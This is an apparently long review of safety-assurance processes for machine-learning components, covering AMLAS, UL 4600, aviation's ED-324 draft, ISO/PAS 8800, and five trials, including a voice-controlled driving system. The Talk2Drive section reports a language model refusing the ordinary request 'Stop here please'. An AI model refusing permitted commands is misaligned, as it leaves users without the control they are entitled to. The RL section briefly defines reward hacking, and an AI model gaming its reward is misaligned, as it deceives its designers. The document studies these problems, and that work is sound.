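The European committee adapted the sequence of ISO 14971, but other groups decided that learned or autonomous systems needed their own documents. The University of York published AMLAS, a process for building a learned component and arguing that it is safe. The standards organisation UL wrote UL 4600, which requires an assurance case for an autonomous product but prescribes no development process. In aviation, regulators and industry are writing a development cycle for learned components that leaves the existing software standard in place. An engineer who knows the V-model would recognise much of this.

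### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe a six-stage process in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. At each stage, developers produce evidence and fill in an argument pattern, a ready-made diagram that links a safety claim to its supporting documents. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which reports a trial on an emergency brake. AMLAS is voluntary guidance, although it marks its essential elements with "shall". It mainly concerns models trained on labelled examples before the product enters service.

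For the camera that watches the blade, the stages would look roughly like this:

| Stage | Work on the camera | Main evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the camera must do, given the brake and any other protection | Descriptions of the machine, workshop and component, and the requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated safety requirements |
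| 2. Safety requirements | Turn "detect a hand near the blade" into quantities that a tester can measure | Measurable requirements, and results of expert review or simulation | The measurable requirements preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect images, including gloves and poor light | Data requirements with a justification, three datasets, a log of decisions, validation results | The data are sufficient |
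| 4. Model learning | Train several models and choose one | Development log, internal test results | The team developed the model appropriately |
| 5. Verification | Have independent testers try to make the model fail | A log, and results for every requirement | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole machine and monitor it | A log of erroneous behaviour, integration test results | The machine stays safe even when the model is wrong |

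In the second stage, developers deal with the specification problem much as Salay and colleagues suggested, by writing down how to recognise a right answer. In one of the York examples, a car's detector has to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. The team turns this into a rule that the box the model draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Developers must also set requirements for robustness, such as detecting people in any pose. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30.

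In the data stage, developers specify that the images must be relevant to the intended use, cover its conditions, have accurate labels and contain a suitable balance of cases. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. For label accuracy, they cite a study of retinal scans labelled by three specialists. The same model made 30% fewer errors when the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote.

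Developers use one dataset to build the model and another to test it internally, but they never see a third, the verification data. If they knew that the camera missed a certain striped glove, they could add that glove to the training images and pass verification while the model still missed other unusual gloves. The people who collect verification data also look for difficult combinations that a representative sample would rarely contain, such as fog, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

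When a model fails an internal test, its developers can look for a pattern, such as more errors in bright sunlight, and collect more images of that kind. Delseny and colleagues distinguish sources of error that help explain why this may not work. The type of model may be unable to represent the right answer, the training examples may be unrepresentative by chance, or the training algorithm may stop at a poor solution. More images help when the examples are unrepresentative but may do little about the other two problems.

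At the verification stage, testers must check every requirement at least once, by experiment or by mathematical proof. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes slightly gives little evidence of how well the network performs in rain.

During deployment, engineers design the rest of the system to tolerate the model's mistakes. In one example, a pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames, the majority would be right about 94% of the time if the errors were independent, but errors in consecutive frames often aren't.

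An honest developer who completes all six AMLAS stages has far better grounds for a safety claim than one who applies only the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. But AMLAS does not explain how to derive its numbers. The level of acceptable risk has to come from outside AMLAS, and at many points the developer must "justify" that something is sufficient, with no rule for judging the justification. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that the evidence is hard to produce, that most of it concerns development rather than changes during use, and that engineers have few tools to automate the work. They are promoting a rival framework, and one of them works for the self-driving company Wayve, but they describe the 2021 AMLAS text fairly.

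### Reinforcement learning: plans instead of datasets

In reinforcement learning, a model (called an agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards, usually in a simulator. It creates its own training data, so developers cannot collect and check a dataset beforehand. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning.

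The six stages remain, and the main change is in the data stage, which now produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four data properties apply to the simulator and the training plan. For example, the simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, and the agent must explore enough situations. Requirements concern whole sequences of actions, because a single turn of the wheels is seldom safe or unsafe in itself. Developers also record the reward function, the formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want.

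Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. An independent team also tests it from starting points close to the obstacle:

| | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 missions | Independent test, 500 random missions | Independent test, 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
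| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

They conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the data stage. This is a good argument for having independent testers look for weaknesses, since the vehicle would have passed if it had been tested only on random missions.

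The passing results are weaker than they look, though. With 602 successes in 1,000 missions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 57% to 63%, so the test doesn't establish that the rate is at least 60%. The team would have needed about 626 successes for that. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the team reports only averages. An average of 16 steps could come from 40 steps in a quarter of the missions and 8 in the rest. The formal properties as printed also mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision.

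AMLAS already requires developers to justify both their test results and their translation into formal properties, so none of these problems reflects a missing stage. In an example from its own specialists, weak evidence was accepted under a process written for learned systems, so a new process still needs an assessor who checks the statistics.

The example is also relevant to end-to-end learning, where the Waterloo audits were of little help. Because the agent controls the entire vehicle, the component's requirements are the same as the vehicle's, and there is almost nothing to translate in the second stage. AMLAS can accommodate such a system, but the system's developers lose the benefit of dividing a hard safety claim into smaller ones.

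### UL 4600: an argument without a process

UL published the first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in April 2020. It covers a complete product, such as a car without a human driver, whereas AMLAS covers one component. The product's developer must build an assurance case and have it assessed independently. The standard lists topics and known pitfalls for the assurance case to address, and grades them by how freely the developer may leave them out. It doesn't set a pass mark, such as a number of test miles.

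Under UL 4600, a developer could use ISO 26262 for the brakes and AMLAS for the pedestrian detector, and cite the results of both. UL 4600 requires the developer to explain why the combined evidence shows that the car is safe, though it has no stages comparable to those of the V-model. A developer can complete every activity listed in a process standard without giving this explanation.

UL 4600's list of pitfalls resembles the table of hazards in the medical guidance, but a developer who ignores an applicable pitfall can fail the assessment. The standard's approach suits a technology that changes quickly, because developers can use new methods to support an old claim. But a persuasive argument can conceal poor evidence, so UL 4600 relies on expert assessors even more than ISO 14971 does.

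### Is low risk the same as safety?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the usual definition of safety is too narrow. Standards such as ISO 26262 define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but human drivers also have duties that an estimate of risk can miss. They must obey traffic law, and they may not make a journey safer for themselves by endangering others. When a computer replaces the driver, somebody has to build these duties into the car. Koopman and Widen would therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, including a limit on risk.

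The two definitions can lead to different conclusions, as some invented figures show. Suppose that over a certain distance in a city, human drivers cause 60 vehicle occupant deaths and 40 pedestrian deaths, while robotaxis cause 20 and 55. Total deaths fall by a quarter, from 100 to 75, but the risk to pedestrians rises by more than a third. A developer who compared only the totals would call the robotaxis safer, even though people who walk because they can't afford a taxi would be worse off.

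Defenders of risk-based definitions can reply that the problem is adding up risk across groups, not the concept of risk. A committee could require a separate limit for each group, and Werling and colleagues' proposed comparison with human drivers would work just as well for pedestrians alone. ISO 26262 also defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts, which can include fairness.

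This reply is less convincing when applied to the law. A car that rolls slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction causes almost no expected harm, so a limit on risk would rarely forbid it. But traffic law already does, and a safety standard does not have to repeat every law. Obeying the law can also conflict with safety, as when a car must cross a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. Still, someone has to turn the law into design requirements before the car drives on public roads, and an honest developer could overlook this step if the standard left it out. Koopman and Widen make a good case for adding requirements but a weaker one for replacing the definition.

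Most of their argument concerns automation in general and would apply equally to a self-driving car programmed by hand. Learning adds one complication. A programmer can write a rule to stop at every stop sign, but a model trained on human driving may learn to roll through them because people do.

### Aviation adds a second V

Under DO-178C, developers of airliner software trace each requirement down to the code and back. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers can't do this for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular numerical parameter serves. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

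The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance". An early version, reported in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), moved the focus of assurance to the data and the learning process. EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would also perform adequately on new data. A later definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, requires developers to provide evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs, generalises and resists disturbances well enough.

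The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are turning this into a joint document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It joins two Vs into a W:

1. System engineers allocate requirements to a "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing around them.
2. Down the first V, developers specify and collect the data, then design and train the model.
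3. Up the first V, they verify the datasets and the trained model against the requirements.
4. Down the second V, software engineers implement the frozen model under DO-178C, and hardware engineers follow the equivalent hardware standard, DO-254.
5. Up the second V, engineers check that the installed model performs like the trained one, and then test the whole system.

The verified model at the middle peak of the W in effect becomes the specification that ordinary programmers work from. A reviewer can trace the code to a description of the network but still cannot trace a parameter to a safety requirement. The evidence from the first V has to make up for this missing traceability.

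One objective in EASA's guidance is to give quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can be on new data than in its tests. A standard bound from statistics applies to a finished model and *n* independent test samples that its developers did not use to build it. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / (2*n*))

With 10,000 samples, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1% supports a claim that the true rate is at most 2.2%. Reducing the added term to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million samples. The bound does not hold if the aircraft meets conditions that the samples do not represent. Practical methods for meeting such objectives still needed research when EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* described the aims of the agency's project on approving machine learning.

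The committee has therefore limited the first issue to supervised learning in models that do not change in service, as described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about the draft. The draft also excludes levels A and B, the two highest of aviation's design assurance levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety.

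The committee describes this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Another reason for the limit is that the stricter safety targets are hard to demonstrate by testing. Aviation's targets for complete systems are roughly one failure in 100,000 flight hours for failures of the severity that corresponds to level C, one in 10 million for level B and one in a billion for level A. If a learned component is critical to the function, testing can plausibly provide enough evidence for the level C target but is very unlikely to do so for the other two.

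### A disagreement between regulators

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence required and recorded it in an "issue paper", which the agency usually uses for novel designs. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can accommodate machine learning if applicants supply enough supporting data.

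This is the strongest evidence from aviation against the need for a new process, but the case was easy. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore the advice. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that took more computing power, so its developers could presumably calculate the right answer for any test case, whereas no such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in fog.

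The FAA also worries that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the model installed in the aircraft too little. It expects applicants to show, among other things, how large the finished model's errors are, how sensitive it is to small changes in its input and how it behaves outside its intended range. The concern is reasonable, because direct measurements don't depend on the unproven link between careful data collection and low risk. However, such measurements miss conditions that nobody thought to test, and careful data requirements may reveal them.

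*Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with an early list of learning assurance objectives. Only three of them covered more than half of the list. The objectives came from a draft by the committee that Kaakai co-chairs, so the result shows that the list contained new material but not that every item was necessary.

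The committee has had trouble finishing the standard. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, and publication was then planned for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

Meanwhile, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its third concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). EASA's guidance now covers more kinds of AI than the industry document meant to help manufacturers comply.

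### What the V-model lacks

Placed next to the V-model, AMLAS and the aviation draft differ from it mainly in the middle:

| V-model | AMLAS | ED-324 draft | How much is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse hazards and set system requirements | Input from the system's own safety process | Existing aviation standards, with some added interpretation | Almost nothing |
| Specify the software | Requirements for performance and robustness | Requirements for the machine learning constituent | Renamed, but many requirements are now error rates |
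| No counterpart | Specify, collect and validate data | Data management | New |
| Design and write code | Choose and train a model | Model design | Training replaces programming |
| Test modules | Internal tests, then verification on hidden data | Verification of data and model | Partly renamed, but hiding the data is new |
| Build and integrate | Deployment | Implementation under DO-178C and DO-254 | Renamed |
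| Test the system | Test scenarios in the complete system | Existing aviation standards | Renamed |
| Operate and maintain | Monitor assumptions and log errors | Monitoring largely a matter for the wider system | Extended to cover changes in the surroundings |

Some requirements that seem new resemble existing practice. Checking that the installed model matches the trained one is much like checking that a compiler has translated a program correctly, and independent verification is also long established. Hiding the test data matters more than it does for conventional software, where a programmer who knows the test cases can still write a correct program.

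Data management is the largest addition, but a committee could insert even this stage into an existing lifecycle through binding text, as ISO did for road vehicles with ISO/PAS 8800.

Both processes also depend on the older system-level work. The AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, and the assurance case for the wider system has to support that assumption. If the engineers working on the wider system overlook a hazard, as the designers of the 737 MAX software did, a developer can complete all six AMLAS stages and produce a model that reliably follows incorrect requirements.

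## Trials on real components

Few teams have published results from applying these documents to a particular learned component. The components in five published trials range from a battery gauge with three inputs to a language model that takes spoken orders from a driver. Four of the teams tested a trained model, but only in simulation, on recorded data or on a test bench, and the fifth did a paper analysis without testing one.

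### A battery gauge

An electric car has to estimate how much charge its battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) used a learned charge estimator as a case study to work out how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800.

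Estimating a battery's charge is a favourable case for machine learning. The estimator receives only voltage, current and temperature, and a laboratory can measure the true charge. The correct output is therefore easier to define than in pedestrian detection, where the category "pedestrian" is vague.

The team first applied ISO/PAS 8800 to the learned model and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts. They then added a conventional monitor, which reads voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures, such as sticking at one value or drifting by a constant amount. The team assigned the measures against these failures to either the monitor or the model, and only the model's share needed ISO/PAS 8800. The team itself came up with the idea of using the monitor as the boundary between the two standards.

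The researchers tested how faulty inputs affect a neural network that others had trained. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive measurements, each stored as 64 bits. In each run, the researchers forced one bit to 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery. They covered 62 bits of each input, for a total of 372 runs.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest, even when bits stuck at 0, which distorted the temperature readings most. An engineer therefore could not have ranked the dangers by looking at the inputs alone.

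Some faults also stayed hidden for part of the discharge. When one bit of the voltage value stuck at 1, the fault had no effect until the charge fell below about 44%. The model scales its inputs to between 0 and 1, and this bit is already 1 for any value from 0.5 up to 1. At a scaled voltage of 0.4, the fault changes the value to 1.6, which a simple range check would catch. But if the same bit sticks at 0, a reading of 0.9 becomes 0.225, which is wrong but within the range.

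Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the monitor has to detect such faults, but they did not test the monitor. The monitor also reads the voltage, as the model does, so a broken voltage sensor could give both of them false readings. The researchers compared the model's estimate under each fault with its fault-free estimate, not with the true charge, so the test shows how sensitive the model is to faults but not how accurate it is.

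A bigger problem is that the training data cover six discharge cycles, while the worst hazard arises during charging. The team believes the results also illustrate what would happen during charging, but a developer following ISO/PAS 8800 would have to analyse this gap in the data and specify a countermeasure.

The trial therefore ended without an integrity level, an error limit or a verdict on compliance. But engineers know how to do most of the remaining work. They can record charging cycles, derive the error limit from the battery's chemistry and test the monitor.

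### SMIRK, an emergency brake in a simulator

An earlier trial took on a harder task and went much further. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that a Swedish consortium of researchers and companies built for a driving simulator. The team used SOTIF to analyse the hazards and AMLAS to build the safety case, and published both the software and the evidence.

The driving conditions are kept as simple as possible. The car travels at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. When radar finds an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data.

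The anomaly detector is there because of the hazard analysis. The system can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for nothing. The team judged that a driver can often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but can do almost nothing about a sudden emergency stop. They therefore set a strict limit on false detections. Engineers from another company in the consortium, who had not helped to develop the model, then tested it on 208,884 new images:

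| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, but 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

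The pedestrian detector alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but caused the system to miss more pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 missed pedestrians, about nine for every false detection removed. Some of the false detections would have been harmless, because the testers counted a detection as false if the model drew its box too loosely around a real person.

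The team concluded that the component met every requirement, but the published numbers raise two doubts. One is that the complete component's rate of sequences with repeated misses, 2.3%, is within the limit used in the results but more than twice the limit in the written requirement.

The other doubt is that the additional misses were spread very unevenly across the three computer-generated people in the test images. A male road worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses, a child for 203 and a businesswoman for 13, all within 50 metres. If the three people appear equally often at that distance, as the scripted scenarios suggest, the complete component missed the road worker in about 8% of images, which is above the 7% limit. The anomaly detector had been trained on three people in casual and business clothes, so it probably classed the worker's clothing as an anomaly.

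The team did look for weak spots of this kind. The detector had trouble seeing children from far away, so they checked children separately and found that the component met its requirements for them within 80 metres. They published no similar check for the road worker. A sceptical outside reader with the same tables might have noticed this omission.

The team also ran the whole system through 25 scenarios with pedestrians. Six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions already make 30 pairs, so the scenarios cannot cover every pair of conditions, although the team states that they do. The system braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided a collision in 23 scenarios. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. The team still counted this as a pass, because the requirement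 was to start braking.

AMLAS does not set the numbers, so the team had to choose them. They took the 93% figure from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and checked by experiment that it was workable, but they did not derive it from a limit on injuries. They also had to decide which part of the image to give the anomaly detector, and had to switch the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

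The simulator made this work much easier than it would be on a road. It labelled every image perfectly, and the only objects that were not pedestrians were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. A real braking system must handle dogs, bins and bus shelters. The team acknowledges that it is still unclear how developers should specify such negative examples when using synthetic data.

### A hazard without an integrity level

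Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analysed a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). The learned component determines whether the car is on a suitable road. If it mistakes a nearby ordinary road for the motorway, the car may offer hands-off driving where the system can't steer safely.

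Under ISO 26262, developers rate a hazard by its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people can control it. The team gave this hazard the second-lowest rating for how often the situation occurs and middling ratings for the other two. That made it "QM", for quality management, which means it needs no ASIL. It would have been ASIL A if the team had judged the situation one step more common.

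SOTIF leads to a different result because it requires a closer look at any hazard that could injure someone and that people can't always control, however rarely it occurs. A developer who used only ISO 26262 could therefore have treated the component as ordinary software, and guidance on applying ISO 26262 to machine learning would not have changed that. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that developers often assume a QM component cannot be dangerous.

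They then assumed that the remaining risk was too high and used ISO/PAS 8800 to derive nine requirements for the component. They call the result a proof of concept. They chose the numbers themselves and did not train or test a model. One requirement is that at least 99% of classifications are correct and that at most one is false in ten hours. The component produces a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, it makes at least 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit allows at least 1,800 errors, while the ten-hour limit allows one.

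Another requirement is that the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less if its estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds. On a motorway, that could cause a serious crash. An assessor would probably notice this quickly, but the team derived its requirements from the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends and still listed this one in its final set.

The team proposes measuring errors in tests, estimating the risk and tightening the requirements until the risk is low enough. The target could be, for example, one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so to meet that target, at most one in 1,000 of these errors could lead to an undesired event. To show directly with 95% confidence that the target is met, the team would need about 3 million kilometres without such an event.

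### Does the FAME monitor offer a path to certification?

A team at National Taiwan University built FAME, a system that monitors a detector, instead of trying to perfect the detector itself. *Taming Silent Failures* presents FAME as a "concrete pathway to certification" under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language that can express times and distances, and a program turns the rule into monitoring software. In the trial, the rule required the detector to report each pedestrian within 30 metres in front of the car, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of video frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

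The team ran 100 ordinary scenarios in a driving simulator and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. In one flagged case, glare from a low sun made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

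With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. There were no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, and the team calculates that the true false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario lasts a minute, a rate of 3.6% would mean about two false alarms an hour, which could be dangerous if each alarm triggered an emergency stop.

The percentage also makes the test look harder than it was. The team counted a run as a failure if it broke the rule, then checked whether a monitor built from the same rule detected the failure. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The team suggests adding a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. That rule can be checked in a simulator, where the real pedestrians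 are known, but a monitor in a car would need another pedestrian detector to check it.

The certification argument depends on splitting an ASIL D requirement between the learned detector and a simpler monitor, which engineers could develop to a lower level such as ASIL B. But the detector would then have to reach ASIL B too. The monitor would also have to meet the requirement by itself, and it can't because it doesn't detect pedestrians. No assessor reviewed the argument, and the team did not test what the car should do after an alarm.

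The trial does support the smaller claim that a lightweight monitor with a clear specification can detect when a detector's output flickers or a tracked pedestrian disappears, and that developers can assess that monitor by conventional methods.

### Spoken orders to a language model

The hardest case was a language model that controls a car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested Talk2Drive, a published research system. In Talk2Drive, a speech recognition program transcribes what the driver says, a language model chooses an action, and a script carries it out.

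They concentrated on the hazards of a late response and a response that doesn't match what the driver wants. They analysed delay under ISO 21448. In ISO/PAS 8800, mismatched behaviour comes under "value alignment", which covers both human values and the system's intended purpose.

ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five measures for value alignment, and Feakins and colleagues looked for a practical version of each:

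| Measure | Practical version | Difficulty for a carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Try to provoke harmful behaviour, in general or in the car | The range of possible inputs is enormous |
| Ethical framework | Argue that the system is ethically acceptable | Someone still has to define the values |
| Value specification | Give the model written instructions | Nobody has shown that this works for safety-critical control |
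| Reward modelling | Train the model further on people's judgements | It is expensive, and usually only the model's developer can do it |
| Robustness testing | Test the model on a well-defined task | Driving commands are open-ended |

Most of the difficulties arise because the carmaker did not build the model. A carmaker that buys access to a general-purpose model usually can't see the training data, so it can't analyse the data for gaps as ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

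The team spoke 30 commands to Talk2Drive with each of four models, which newer ones have since replaced. They compared the chosen actions with those of a simple program that looks for keywords:

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance covered in the longest delay at 50 km/h | Same action as the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m | 21 of 30 |
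| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105 s | 1.5 km | 19 of 30 |

These delays are much too long for steering. But Feakins and colleagues go too far when they call models that reason before answering entirely unsuitable for cars. They base this conclusion mainly on one preview model in one configuration, and delays depend on hardware and settings.

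The last column measures agreement with the keyword program, not correctness. When the driver said "Please speed up", the program selected a change to the left lane, and all four models were scored as matching because they did the same. The team acknowledges that a model may disagree with the program because it interpreted the driver's request more accurately.

In one run, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not help with that request. In another, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech program transcribed nothing, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the left lane. A few lines of conventional code could reject an empty command, and a separate stop button would work even if the model refused a request. Developers could specify both under the older standards. No such simple check can determine whether the model has understood an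 unusual but valid request.

Feakins and colleagues started a safety argument for the system but did not finish it. They could not show that a carmaker can select a suitably aligned model, or say how a safety monitor would work. Part of the problem is that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment. The medical committee avoided the subject by excluding generative AI from its guidance.

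### Did the standard or the problem decide the outcome?

Four of the teams used ISO/PAS 8800 and ended up in very different positions:

| Trial | Main documents | Input | Source of the right answer | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery gauge | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 | 900 numbers per estimate | Laboratory measurement | One robustness test, with a manageable list of remaining work |
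| SMIRK | SOTIF, AMLAS | About 361,000 pixels per image | Simulator | A complete safety case, with two doubtful results |
| Hands-off driving | ISO 26262, SOTIF, ISO/PAS 8800 | Camera, radar and satellite position | A map, in principle | Nine requirements and no test |
| FAME | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 | Video | Simulator | 29 of 31 failures detected |
| Talk2Drive | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | Any spoken sentence | None | An unfinished safety argument |

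The amount of evidence a team could produce seems to depend more on having a clear right answer than on the size of the input. With three colour values per pixel, a SMIRK image contains about 1,200 times as many numbers as the battery model's input, yet the SMIRK team produced far more evidence. The simulator supplied the right answer for every image, so the team could count errors and compare them with a limit. For many spoken commands, even people might disagree about the right action.

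The five teams had different aims and budgets, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the standard from the effect of the problem. SMIRK had the clearest answers, but it was also a two-year project and the only one to follow a process written for learned systems, AMLAS, from start to finish. The process probably helped. Without the hazard analysis, the team might have been satisfied with a detector that was right 96% of the time and never have set the limit on false detections that the detector failed to meet. But no one built a second version without AMLAS for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

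The trials provide even less evidence about integrity levels. No team tried to demonstrate a failure rate within a SIL range, and the hands-off function had an identified hazard but no ASIL. SMIRK's 7% limit applies to single images and can't be converted to dangerous failures per hour without knowing how errors cluster.

### Who checked the work

In all five cases, the people who reported the results had also done the work or belonged to the same project. SMIRK came closest to an independent check because its testers worked for a different company, but that company was a partner in the project. The partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team largely removed the records of who had contributed what, although an assessor would want those records.

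Independent certification has so far mostly covered organisations. SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025) announces a certificate for the Chinese carmaker's safety process. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the management processes of a development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Suriyanarayanan's *World First* (2026) reports the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, for a Synopsys chip design that protects data travelling through the car's network. The design is not a trained model, so none of these certificates shows that an assessor has accepted the evidence for a learned component.

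Railway projects show some signs of outside involvement. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports lessons from a driverless regional train that would use machine learning to detect obstacles, but both authors work for Siemens, which makes trains. In safe.trAIn, a German project on the same kind of train, testing organisations prepared a conceptual assessment, according to Fraunhofer, but they were also project partners. SAFEXPLAIN, a European project covering cars, trains and spacecraft, planned a review by certification experts within the project and a separate assessment by outside experts, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

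## What engineers, recalls and crash investigations show

None of the published trials followed a component into everyday use. Interviews with people who develop or certify AI and records of products that later went wrong cover some of what the trials left out.

### What certification experts complain about

Explainable AI methods try to show why a model gave a particular answer, for instance by highlighting the pixels that influenced it most. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to find out whether such methods could help with certification. They asked how the experts used explanations, whether the methods achieved their goal, and what certification would require of them.

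The experts had successfully used explanations to find errors in models and to check whether the models' behaviour was plausible, but they were much more doubtful about using explanations as proof of safety. Almost all thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. Different methods can also give different explanations for the same decision, and an assessor can't tell which one is right.

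Some of their complaints concern missing guidance, and others concern requirements that developers may be unable to meet:

| Complaint | Type of problem | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't know which explanation method suits their product | Missing guidance | Advice for particular uses |
| Nobody has said how transparent a system must be | Missing requirement, and perhaps no way to measure it | A binding metric, if a sound one exists |
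| Passing one test says little about similar inputs | An assumption behind conventional testing fails | Different or much larger tests |
| An explanation submitted as evidence may be wrong | Manufacturers can hardly guarantee that it is right | Certifiers who examine how the manufacturer produced it |

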